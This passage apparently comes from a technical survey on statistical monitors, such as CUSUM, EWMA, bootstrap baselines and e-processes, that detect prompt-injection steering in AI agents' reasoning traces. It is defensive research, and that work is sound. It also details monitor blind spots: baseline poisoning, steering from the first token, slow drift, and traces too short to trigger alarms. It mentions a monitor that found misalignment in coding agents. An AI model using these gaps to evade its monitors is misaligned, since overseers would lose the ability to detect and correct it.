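The median is less precise than the mean on clean, normally distributed data, so it makes sense to use robust estimates first and ordinary ones afterwards. In *A Robust X̄ Control Chart*, Schoonhoven and Does use a robust chart to find disturbed data, then apply a more efficient estimator of the spread to what remains. However, Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn against deleting outliers without investigating them, because they may be part of the normal variation.

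Bashari and colleagues measured how outliers in the calibration sample affect detection, using images and tabular data rather than reasoning traces. In six image datasets, they mixed 5% outliers into the calibration sample and aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%. The detector caught about half as many outliers as it did with a clean sample. Automatically removing the top-scoring 5% of the sample raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%, because some of the removed cases were normal. When the researchers instead labelled the 50 highest-scoring cases and removed only the true outliers, the detector caught about 90% as many outliers as it did with a clean sample, and the false alarm rate stayed below 1%.

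Fifty labels take little work to produce, and the method would be easy to apply to traces, but it depends on attacks scoring higher than normal traces. An attacker who can get low-scoring traces into the baseline might instead lower the threshold and cause many false alarms.

### Comparing average traces

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) sets out a complete calibration procedure for AI agents at financial institutions. The procedure converts each trace into a single embedding with a fixed embedding model. It then averages the embeddings of the validated traces and scales the result to length 1 to get a reference direction, g, called the Golden Path. It requires at least 500 traces for high-risk agents, 200 for medium-risk and 50 for low-risk.

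In production, the monitor averages the embeddings of the latest 100 traces in the same way to get p, and computes the cosine distance between g and p. Because both have length 1, this is simply

D = 1 − g·p

The baseline must also cover the agent's documented tasks and have a spread below a set ceiling, and people must review at least 10% of its traces. If reviewers pick 50 of 500 traces at random and five of the 500 are attacks, they have a 59% chance of missing all five. Those five would barely move the average embedding, because every embedding has the same length. But the limits on a chart of individual traces depend on the extremes, so for that chart it would be better to review the highest-scoring traces.

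Even when nothing has changed, D is above zero, because two averages of different samples never match exactly. Narayanan and Nagaraj find out how large it normally gets with a bootstrap, which means resampling from the baseline. For a high-risk agent with 500 baseline traces, the steps are:

1. Draw 500 traces from the baseline with replacement, so that the same trace can come up more than once, and compute their average direction.
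2. Draw another 100 in the same way and compute theirs.
3. Record the cosine distance between the two averages.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and set the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the repeats exceed.

The bootstrap is "matched" because its sample sizes equal those in production. A common shortcut is to split the baseline into two halves and measure the distance between them. The sampling variance of an average of n traces is proportional to 1/n, and the expected distance between two averages of normal traces grows with the sum of their variances. Two halves of 250 traces give 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, but comparing the full baseline of 500 with 100 production traces gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. The half-split threshold is therefore too low, and in the simulation it flagged normal high-risk agents roughly 90% of the time instead of 5%.

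A 50% difference has such a large effect because the distance combines random errors from all 128 dimensions of the simulated embeddings, and these errors largely average out. If the noise is equal in every direction, the distance between two normal averages varies by only about 12% around its expected value. The 5% threshold is then about 20% above the typical half-split distance. The typical production distance is 50% above the half-split distance, so nearly every normal window crosses the threshold.

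With smaller baselines the error goes the other way:

| Agent | Baseline traces | Half-split variance | Production variance | Half-split threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Too low |
| Medium-risk | 200 | 0.020 | 0.015 | Too high |
| Low-risk | 50 | 0.080 | 0.030 | Far too high |

For one low-risk agent, the half-split threshold was 0.126 and the matched threshold was about 0.052. Using the half-split threshold reduced a clear alarm to a mild one.

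Using the matched bootstrap, Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor on 17 simulated agents, and it fully separated the ten normal agents from the seven with injected drift. The normal agents had distances of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times their thresholds. The drifted agents had distances of 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds, all above the 1.5 at which the system takes an agent offline.

This is very little evidence about real reasoning, because the study used no language model. It generated each agent's embeddings as random vectors scattered around a chosen direction, and simulated drift by turning that direction more than 30 degrees. The study doesn't show whether a prompt injection moves real trace embeddings nearly that much. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. At the chosen false alarm rates (5%, 1% and 10% for the three levels of risk), a correctly calibrated monitor would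 flag none of the ten normal agents about 55% of the time.

The procedure monitors drift across sessions, so it will miss isolated attacks. The distance grows roughly with the square of the share of steered traces. A rough calculation from the study's thresholds suggests that 15 to 20 of the latest 100 traces would need to carry the full injected shift before a high-risk agent typically crossed its threshold. For other monitors too, the threshold should come from the same comparison, with the same sample sizes, that the monitor makes in production.

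### When to discard the baseline

A new model version can reason differently, and a threshold set for one model can fail on another. When the version changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj require the operator to suspend the agent, discard the reference direction and recent traces, and build a new baseline before the agent resumes work. They also require revalidation after any change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model. Software can detect a prompt change by comparing a hash, a short code computed from the prompt's text, with the one on file. A new embedding model assigns different numbers to the same trace, which makes the old reference direction meaningless, so the operator has to recompute every baseline that uses that direction.

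Operators don't always know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a provider's documentation may describe a different model from the one it now serves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check for changes. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services, asked for one token and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared the averages of consecutive sets of 24 requests and flagged only jumps far outside the usual variation. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services. None involved the 19 OpenAI services in the sample.

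The check costs about 14 cents a year per service at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Customers of closed reasoning models could instead rerun a fixed set of tasks each day and compare the trace lengths. Chauvin and colleagues' test can detect a single step of further training, which may be far too small to affect a baseline, so an alarm is a reason to recheck the baseline, not necessarily to discard it. If the change happened while the operator was still collecting the baseline, the operator shouldn't pool the traces from before and after it.

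A change in the mix of tasks affects monitoring less when each group has its own chart, as in the exam-season example. But a new kind of task has no baseline, so the operator has to collect one before monitoring it.

Correlation between successive traces can make the limits wrong from the start. One user may ask several related questions in a row, so long traces tend to follow one another. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring traces is 0.3 and fades steadily with distance. The average of 100 traces then has a standard error 36% larger than the formula for independent traces gives, and the false alarm rate at three-sigma limits rises from 0.27% to about 2.8%. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their bootstrap has this weakness because it draws traces independently. They suggest a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive traces, preserving the correlation within each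 run. The usual alternative in industry is to fit a time-series model that predicts each measurement from earlier ones, then chart the prediction errors.

Baselines also go out of date gradually. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the original estimates with recent data that raised no alarm, and say a rise in false alarms could prompt an earlier check. If the difference is too small to matter in practice, the old limits can stay in place. A person should approve any update, because an attacker can slowly shift a baseline that updates itself.

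## Choosing the chart and working through it

Once an operator has a measurement and a baseline, they still need a rule for when a series of measurements should trigger an alarm. The classic rules are the Shewhart chart, CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). They differ in how much they use earlier measurements, and therefore in the size of change they detect quickly.

All of them work on standardised scores. If x is the measurement at one step of a trace, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in the baseline for the same kind of task, the score is

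z = (x − μ) / σ

A score of 1 is one standard deviation, or one sigma, above normal. A step can be a sentence, a paragraph or an agent's action, as long as the baseline uses the same unit.

### Three ways to use the past

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest score and alarms when it is more than three sigma from zero. If normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution, 0.27% of them go that far by chance, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 steps. The chart detects large jumps well but small, lasting shifts poorly. After the mean rises by one sigma, only 2.3% of scores exceed the upper limit, and the alarm takes 44 steps on average.

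CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates the evidence:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

The chart alarms when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. In the university lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains why the formula needs the allowance k and the reset at zero. A plain running total of normal scores wanders further from zero over time. Subtracting k at every step pulls the total down, so only a lasting rise of more than k can push it up. The reset discards old evidence that the process was normal, which would otherwise delay the alarm. The best k is half the shift the operator wants to detect, so the common choice of 0.5 targets a shift of one sigma. Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection.

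The EWMA is a running average that gives recent scores more weight:

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

The EWMA chart alarms when Eₜ is more than L√(λ/(2 − λ)) from zero. The square root is the long-run standard deviation of the average, so L is the number of standard deviations allowed, like the 3 in a three-sigma chart. The weight λ controls how quickly old scores fade. At λ = 0.2, the last five scores carry 67% of the total weight, and at λ = 1 the EWMA becomes a Shewhart chart. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives the best weights for an average run length of 500 on normal data. They are 0.05 for a shift of half a sigma, 0.12 to 0.15 for one sigma, about 0.36 for two and about 0.7 for three.

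The next table gives the average number of steps to an alarm for charts that detect shifts in either direction. The Shewhart and EWMA figures are from Lucas and Saccucci. The CUSUM figures, for k = 0.5 and h = 5, are from the statistics software company JMP, except the two-sigma figure, which comes from an approximation explained below.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.05 | CUSUM |
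|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.25 sigma | 374 | 150 | 84 | 139 |
| 0.5 sigma | 201 | 42 | 29 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 55 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigma | 7.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 | about 4 |

CUSUM and an EWMA with a suitable weight perform almost equally well, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of k or λ. The Shewhart chart becomes faster than both EWMAs only at shifts of about three sigma, where it takes 2.15 steps and the EWMA with λ = 0.2 takes 2.38. Bourazas shows that a three-sigma Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, which makes it the ideal chart for a shift of six sigma.

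For reasoning traces, this suggests using different charts for different measurements. A Shewhart chart is enough for the length of a finished trace, which is a single number that OverThink can multiply by ten or more. A modest, lasting change in sentence scores needs a CUSUM or an EWMA. Short bursts are harder to detect. Von Recum and colleagues observed a burst of doubt that lasted five sentences. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 to climb from 0 to 5 in that span, the scores must average 1.5 sigma above normal. Factories often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together to cover both large and small shifts.

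### A 12-step example

Suppose that after its fifth reasoning step, an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction. The standardised scores below are invented. The CUSUM is set to detect increases, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The EWMA has λ = 0.2 and a limit of 1.0, which is three times its standard deviation of √(0.2/1.8) = 1/3.

| Step | Score | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
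| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 1.5 | **5.7** | **1.06** |

At step 6, the CUSUM adds 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 to zero. At step 7 it adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and so on until the total passes 5 at step 12. The EWMA crosses its limit at the same step. The Shewhart chart never alarms, because the highest score is 1.9.

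The last seven scores average 1.3. If steered scores are normally distributed around that value with the usual spread, each has about a 4.5% chance of exceeding three sigma. A Shewhart chart would therefore catch a little over a quarter of such traces within seven steps.

### Dating the change

When a CUSUM chart raises an alarm, it also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is the step after the total was last at zero. Here the last zero is at step 5, so the estimate is step 6. For an agent, an investigator can use this estimate to choose which tool result to examine first. If the total has been above zero since the start of the trace, the estimate is step 1 and the investigator should look at the prompt.

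If scores are normally distributed and the shift is one sigma, z − 0.5 is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the score is after the shift than before it. The sum of these values from a given step to the alarm measures the support for a change at that step, and the last-zero rule estimates that the change began at the step with the largest sum.

In the example, the total is 5.7 for a change at step 6 and 5.5 for a change at step 5, so the data are only e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as likely under a change at step 6. The likelihood for every starting point from step 3 to step 8 is within a factor of 3.4 of the highest. If the agent read one document before step 4 and another before step 6, we could not tell from this chart which one caused the change.

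An investigator would therefore be better off with a range of dates. In *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, Saha and Ramdas (2025) construct one by testing each possible date and keeping those that the data do not rule out. They simulate normal sequences to estimate how often the detector would reach each date without a false alarm, and adjust the tests accordingly. The resulting set has a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the true date, provided the alarm did not come before the change. Their method works with any detector, whereas earlier methods applied only to CUSUM and needed the exact distributions before and after the change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) removes the need to specify either distribution.

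### Run lengths and the 40-step trace

The average run length of a one-sided CUSUM has no simple exact formula, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is accurate for the values used here:

ARL ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

Scores arrive in discrete steps, so the total usually overshoots the threshold, and the 1.166 corrects for this. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b and 2kb are both 6.166. The formula gives (476.3 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 steps between false alarms.

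JMP's figures support this. Running one CUSUM for increases and another for decreases doubles the rate of false alarms, so JMP's two-sided figure of 465 corresponds to about 930 for each side.

After the mean shifts by δ, the same formula applies with k − δ in place of k. For a one-sigma shift, k − δ is −0.5, and the average time to an alarm is (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 10.3 steps. For a 1.3-sigma shift, the average is about 7 steps, which matches the example.

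An average of 930 steps between false alarms sounds comfortable, but what matters to an operator is the chance of a false alarm in a single trace. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed when the threshold is high. The probability of one within n steps is then

P ≈ 1 − e^(−n/ARL)

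For a normal 40-step trace, this gives a false-alarm probability of 1 − e^(−40/938), or about 4%. The true figure is slightly lower, because the total starts at zero and takes several steps to reach 5. A service handling 10,000 such traces a day could expect around 400 false alarms. A normal 400-step trace would have about a 35% chance of a false alarm, so a threshold that suits short traces will wrongly flag many long ones.

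When a trace is steered from the first token, a chart that starts at zero has to build up all its evidence after the steering begins. Factories have a similar problem when a machine starts up badly adjusted, so they give the chart a head start by setting its initial value partway to the alarm limit. Lucas and Saccucci tried this on data that were about one sigma too high from the beginning. An ordinary EWMA alarmed at the sixth observation, while one that started halfway to its limit alarmed at the third.

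The false alarms added by a head start matter more on short traces than on a production line. If the example's CUSUM starts at 2.5, it has about a 4% chance of reaching 5 before falling to zero on a normal trace, according to the random-walk approximation behind Siegmund's formula. On a production line, this shortens the average run length by only about 4%, which makes little practical difference. In a 40-step trace, it roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm, from 4% to 8%.

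### Several measurements at once

A monitor that tracks several measurements can give each its own chart, but separate charts miss unusual combinations. The standard multivariate version of the Shewhart chart, Hotelling's T², combines them:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements, μ is the list of their baseline means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together. Suppose surprisal and entropy have a correlation of 0.8 in normal traces. The T² limit with the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart is then 11.8. A step that is 1.5 sigma above average on both measurements has a T² of only 2.5. A step that is 1.5 sigma above average on surprisal and 1.5 sigma below on entropy has a T² of 22.5, so it raises an alarm even though neither measurement would do so alone. CUSUM and EWMA also have multivariate versions, which accumulate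 all the measurements over time.

T² works poorly on raw embeddings. An embedding can have hundreds of dimensions, and estimating Σ well enough to invert it takes more baseline observations than dimensions, usually many more. T² is also designed to detect shifts in the average, so it can miss changes in the shape of the distribution.

Kernel methods avoid both restrictions. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two items are, such as two sentence embeddings. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within two samples with similarity between them:

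MMD = average k within sample X + average k within sample Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. Xie and colleagues describe a chart that compares the latest B observations with several blocks of B observations from the baseline, averages the results, and raises an alarm when the standardised average exceeds a threshold. Block length matters a great deal in a short trace. In a trace of 40 sentences, blocks of 20 would produce only 21 overlapping comparisons, and the first would come halfway through.

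Kernels can also divide a finished text into sections. *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* (2025) applies this to sentence embeddings and finds meaningful changes of topic in Taylor Swift's tweets. This could help an investigator locate a decoy in a recorded trace, but it needs the complete text, so it can't stop an agent before it acts.

### What the optimality theory guarantees

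CUSUM has theoretical support as well as a simple formula. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, set out to minimise the worst-case delay among charts whose average run length on normal data is at least some value γ. The worst case is taken over every possible time of change and every possible sequence of normal scores before it. CUSUM's average delay is longest when its total is zero at the time of the change, so the average delay calculated from a fresh start is already the worst-case average.

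Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure for any required run length, however short.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain the reasoning in *Beyond boundaries*, an account of Lorden's work. Running a CUSUM with a threshold of log γ is equivalent to starting a new test at every step and stopping at the first alarm from any of them. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point and alarms when the sum reaches log γ. If nothing has changed, a single test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever alarming, and Lorden showed that the CUSUM's average run length is then at least γ.

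After the change, the sum grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each step:

D = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx

where f₀ is the distribution of normal scores and f₁ is the distribution of steered ones. D measures how much evidence one steered score provides, on average, that a change has happened. The sum has to reach log γ, so for large γ

delay ≈ log γ / D

No chart with the same run length can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. For normal distributions with the same spread whose means differ by δ sigma, D = δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer has a much smaller effect, adding only log 10/D steps to the delay, or about 4.6 for a one-sigma shift.

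These are approximations for very long run lengths. With γ = 938 and a one-sigma shift, the formula gives 13.7 steps, but the CUSUM in the example takes about 10.3. The lower bound on run length is also conservative, since a threshold of 5 guarantees an average of only e⁵, or about 148, steps between false alarms, less than a sixth of the 938 from Siegmund's formula.

The formula is still useful for ruling out weak measurements. An operator who computes the ratio R from steps instead of whole traces can use it as δ. At the same run length, an R of 0.33 gives a delay of more than 120 steps, which is longer than many traces, while an R of 2 gives a delay of between three and four steps.

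Lorden and Moustakides both assumed that the scores are independent and that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Scores from reasoning traces violate all of these assumptions.

### Dependent steps

Each step of a trace builds on earlier ones, so a hard passage tends to produce several high scores in a row. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, scores two steps apart 0.25, and so on, halving each time. The variance of a long sum of scores is then larger than for independent scores by a factor of

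1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

When scores are positively correlated, normal traces push a CUSUM over the threshold far more often, because high scores tend to follow one another and the chart adds them up. In an example from Bourazas with k = 0.5 and h = 3.502, the average run length is 200 for independent scores and 38 for scores with a correlation of 0.5. If the run length of the worked example's chart fell in the same proportion, about 20% of normal 40-step traces would raise an alarm instead of 4%. The real figure would probably be higher, because correlation shortens the run length proportionally more at higher thresholds.

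Charting prediction errors, as factories do, restores the false alarm rate but not the lost information. With a correlation of 0.5, predicting each score from the previous one removes half of a lasting shift from the errors after the first step. A one-sigma shift in the scores becomes a shift of 0.58 sigma in the errors, D falls from 0.5 to 0.17, and the shortest possible detection delay triples. At the same run length as in the example, a CUSUM tuned to the smaller shift would need more than 20 steps to detect it, compared with about 10 for independent scores.

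The theory extends to dependent data. Xie and colleagues describe the statistician Tze Leung Lai's generalised CUSUM, which uses the probability of each observation given all earlier ones. It is also asymptotically optimal under certain conditions. Xie suggests that a change in this conditional distribution is more relevant for language-model interactions.

In principle, rescoring a trace without a suspect document directly gives each token's likelihood ratio, which is its probability with the document divided by its probability without it. A CUSUM would add up the logs of these ratios. This would handle the dependence between tokens, but the chart would also alarm whenever the model legitimately used the document.

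Kernel methods have a similar problem. *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection* assumes that sentences more than m apart are independent, and *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (2026) adds the assumption that the distribution stays constant within each section. These assumptions are reasonable approximations for a text that moves from topic to topic, but they suit reasoning less well because a model may return in its last paragraph to an equation from its first.

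### A baseline that moves and an attack nobody has seen

Normal scores also change over the course of a trace. *ERR+* (2026) measured token entropy in several reasoning models as they worked on maths problems. In correct traces, the running average fell markedly after an initial period of exploration, while in incorrect ones it tended to stay higher.

A single baseline mean would therefore cause false alarms early in a trace and missed attacks late in it. If the first ten steps of normal traces average one sigma above the overall mean, the CUSUM will alarm on roughly half of those traces by step 10. If the final steps average one sigma below the overall mean, an attack that raises them by one sigma will bring them up to that mean, and they will look normal.

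The operator can give each step number its own mean and standard deviation, but entropy does not fall at the same rate in every trace. *ETR* (2026) divided traces into sentences and measured how consistently entropy fell from one sentence to the next. In all three models it tested, shorter traces often had a more consistent fall. A step-by-step baseline will therefore be too low for some long, healthy traces at later steps. A high-entropy trace may also be an honest but failed attempt at a problem.

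The scores may not be normally distributed either. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model. A small number of transition tokens contributed most of the total entropy, while the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost none. Three-sigma limits and Siegmund's formula would be unreliable for data like these. Averaging the scores over each sentence helps, and so does converting each sentence's percentile in the baseline into the matching normal score.

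The distribution after an attack is even harder to specify, because it depends on what the attacker wants and how the model responds. CUSUM still works fairly well if the guess about the size of the shift is wrong. With k = 0.5, it takes 38 steps to detect a half-sigma shift, compared with about 31 for a chart designed for that shift, with k = 0.25 and the same run length. A wrong guess about direction is much more serious, because a one-sided chart is even less likely to raise an alarm when scores fall than when there is no shift. Detecting falls as well, such as the drop in doubt after paraphrasing, requires a second CUSUM, which raises the false alarm rate for a 40-step trace to about 8% at the same threshold.

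The generalised likelihood ratio avoids guessing the size. It tries every starting point and, for each one, uses the shift that fits the data best. For a change in the mean of normal scores, the statistic is the largest value of

(sum of the last m scores)² / 2m

over all m. In the worked example, the maximum at step 12 is 9.2²/14, or 6.0, at m = 7. It gives the same start date as the CUSUM and an estimated shift of 1.3 sigma. The added flexibility also lets the statistic fit random fluctuations more closely, so it needs a higher threshold for the same false alarm rate. In general it also takes more computation, because the monitor can't simply update one running total.

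### Traces that end too soon

Lorden's criterion suits a process that runs until somebody stops it, such as a production line, but a reasoning trace ends by itself, often before a small shift has produced enough evidence. Jia and colleagues' median banking trace has 1,432 tokens, or about 40 steps if a step averages 36 tokens. If steering raises the scores by one sigma for the last ten of those steps, the example's CUSUM has only about an even chance of raising an alarm before the trace ends. A half-sigma shift lasting the whole second half would trigger an alarm in roughly a third of traces.

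An operator could carry the total over from one trace to the next in the same agent task. This would allow more time for evidence to build up, but also for false alarms to occur, and the agent may already have acted between traces. For a single trace, the operator needs to know two probabilities rather than the average run length. The first is the chance of a false alarm before a normal trace ends, which e-processes can limit directly. The second is the chance of an alarm before a steered trace leads to an action.

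## Setting the alarm threshold and handling false alarms

How low the false alarm rate has to be depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles one million traces a day and 100 of them are steered. A monitor that detects 80% of steered traces and flags 1% of normal ones raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general,

odds that an alarm is true = (steered traces / normal traces) × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

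For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.008%, or 80 false alarms a day. The CUSUM in the 12-step example has a 4% false alarm rate on 40-step traces, so it would produce about 40,000 false alarms a day.

This calculation assumes that the detection rate stays at 80%, but with a higher threshold the monitor also misses more attacks. Suppose each trace gets one score, and the scores for steered and unsteered traces follow normal distributions with the same spread. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.008% cuts the detection rate from 80% to 27%, and false alarms still outnumber true ones by three to one. If the threshold is raised further, until there are as many true alarms as false ones, the monitor catches only about 16 of the 100 steered traces.

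One monitor already in use has an alarm rate in this range. According to the news report *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over about five months. Around 1,000 conversations, at most about one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. The monitor is a language model that reads for meaning. Its low alarm rate alone doesn't show how much it missed.

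### Calibrating on each trace's highest score

A chart that checks every step raises a false alarm on a normal trace if its highest value on that trace exceeds the threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to set thresholds for monitors of AI agents. It runs the monitor on a sample of normal traces, records the highest value for each one, and sets the threshold near the top of those values.

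The method works for any running score, including a CUSUM total. Correlated steps, falling entropy and varying trace lengths cause problems for run-length formulas, but here the operator doesn't need to model them because the recorded maxima already include their effects. The traces still have to be independent of one another.

The simplest threshold is the empirical quantile. For a target false alarm rate of 1%, this is the value that 1% of the recorded maxima exceed. In small samples this threshold is too low. If one of 100 calibration traces exceeds it, the expected false alarm rate on new traces is 2/101, almost double the target.

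Conformal risk control, which Schirmer and colleagues use, corrects for this. It picks the most sensitive threshold λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of normal calibration traces, R(λ) is the share of them that would raise an alarm, and α is the target. This amounts to adding one imaginary false alarm to the sample. With 999 traces and a 1% target, nine traces may exceed the threshold. With 99 traces, the same minimum as for a conformal p-value of 1%, none may. A target of 0.008% needs about 12,500 traces.

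Conformal risk control limits the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration samples. If the threshold is the highest value among 99 calibration traces, the true rate has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. With a million traces a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 false alarms daily.

Schirmer and colleagues also use a high-probability version, which replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound U:

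U(λ, n, δ) ≤ α

The true false alarm rate is then at most α for all but a share δ of possible calibration samples. Sadhuka and colleagues calculate a bound of this kind from the binomial distribution, and it requires at least

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

calibration traces. The reason is that n normal traces all score below the required quantile with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Unless that probability is at most δ, even the highest recorded value may be too low. With too few traces, the procedure sets an infinite threshold and the monitor never alarms.

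| Guarantee | Normal traces for a 1% target | Normal traces for a 0.008% target |
|---|---|---|
| The false alarm rate meets the target on average | 99 | about 12,500 |
| It meets the target with 95% probability | 299 | about 37,400 |

The stronger guarantee also makes detection somewhat less sensitive. With 1,000 traces and a 1% target, conformal risk control allows nine to exceed the threshold, while the binomial bound at 95% confidence allows only four.

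At such low targets, even one attack in the calibration sample can make the threshold much too high. A sample of 12,500 traces from the service in the example would contain 1.25 steered traces on average and have a 71% chance of containing at least one. The threshold would then be the sample's highest score, so a single high-scoring attack could set it. As with any baseline, reviewing the highest-scoring traces should catch such an attack.

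### Betting against normal reasoning

An e-process can control false alarms without a sample of maxima, if the operator knows enough about normal scores. It resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at every step that the next score will look abnormal:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜφₜ)

Here φₜ is a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when the score looks abnormal. The stake λₜ, chosen before the score arrives, lies between 0 and 1. If φₜ averages zero or less on normal traces, whatever happened earlier in the trace, the gambler cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality then gives

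P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 1/α. Their expected final wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of getting there, but it can't exceed the initial 1, so that probability is at most α. A monitor with a 1% target therefore alarms when E reaches 100, and one with a 0.008% target alarms at 12,500.

The limit holds for traces of any length, even if the monitor checks E after every step. The example's CUSUM has no such limit, because its chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the trace.

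The likelihood ratio between steered and normal scores is also an e-process. For independent, normally distributed scores and a one-sigma shift, each score z multiplies E by e^(z − 0.5). E accumulates the same evidence as the CUSUM, but without the resets. In the 12-step example, the five normal steps reduce E to 0.11, and the seven steered steps raise it to 33. With a 4% target, the threshold is 25 and the alarm comes at step 12, as with the CUSUM. With a 1% target, there is no alarm by step 12.

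The lack of resets makes late steering harder to detect. After 20 normal steps, log E has typically fallen by 10, and recovering that loss under a one-sigma shift takes another 20 steps. One remedy is to split the initial stake of 1 into 40 equal bets, one starting at each step of a 40-step trace. The bet that starts when the steering does only has to grow 40-fold to offset the split, which takes seven or eight steps.

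The condition on φₜ is also hard to meet. In a reasoning trace, high scores tend to follow one another, so a gambler who raises the stake after each high score can profit from normal reasoning. Subtracting a fixed baseline mean doesn't prevent this. The operator has to use the earlier scores to predict what each score would normally be, and errors in those predictions can break the guarantee.

Sadhuka and colleagues estimated likelihood ratios from data by training a classifier for each step to tell the scores of successful agent runs from those of failed ones. When they set the threshold using Ville's inequality, the monitor exceeded its false alarm limit on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. Schirmer and colleagues also saw violations on solutions from the Mistral model, at targets of 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues' own method, e-valuator, therefore keeps the estimated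 ratio as its running score but sets the threshold from the maximum score each calibration trace reaches.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) avoids calibration by comparing each trace with itself. The method is meant to save computation by stopping a model once more reasoning is unlikely to help. One of its e-processes grows when a signal, such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same, rises above its own slow-moving average. The same settings worked on 12 combinations of models and mathematics datasets. A competing method, calibrated on 50 traces from one combination, transferred poorly to the others.

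A monitor for steering could use this design, but like other within-trace comparisons, it would miss traces steered from the first token. Short traces also limit which betting rules the monitor can use. In Lee and colleagues' tests, one rule designed for long sequences reduced its stakes to zero within the first few steps.

### Whether a single threshold is enough

Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with their much simpler monitor, which applies one calibrated threshold to a verifier's current score. On mathematics solutions, the simple monitor with a high-probability threshold performed about as well as the calibrated e-valuator. It typically raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution, earlier than e-valuator did. On harmful content, each method caught more in one of the two datasets, but the simple monitor was earlier in both.

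The timing result covers only the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases, but late, will look slower even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

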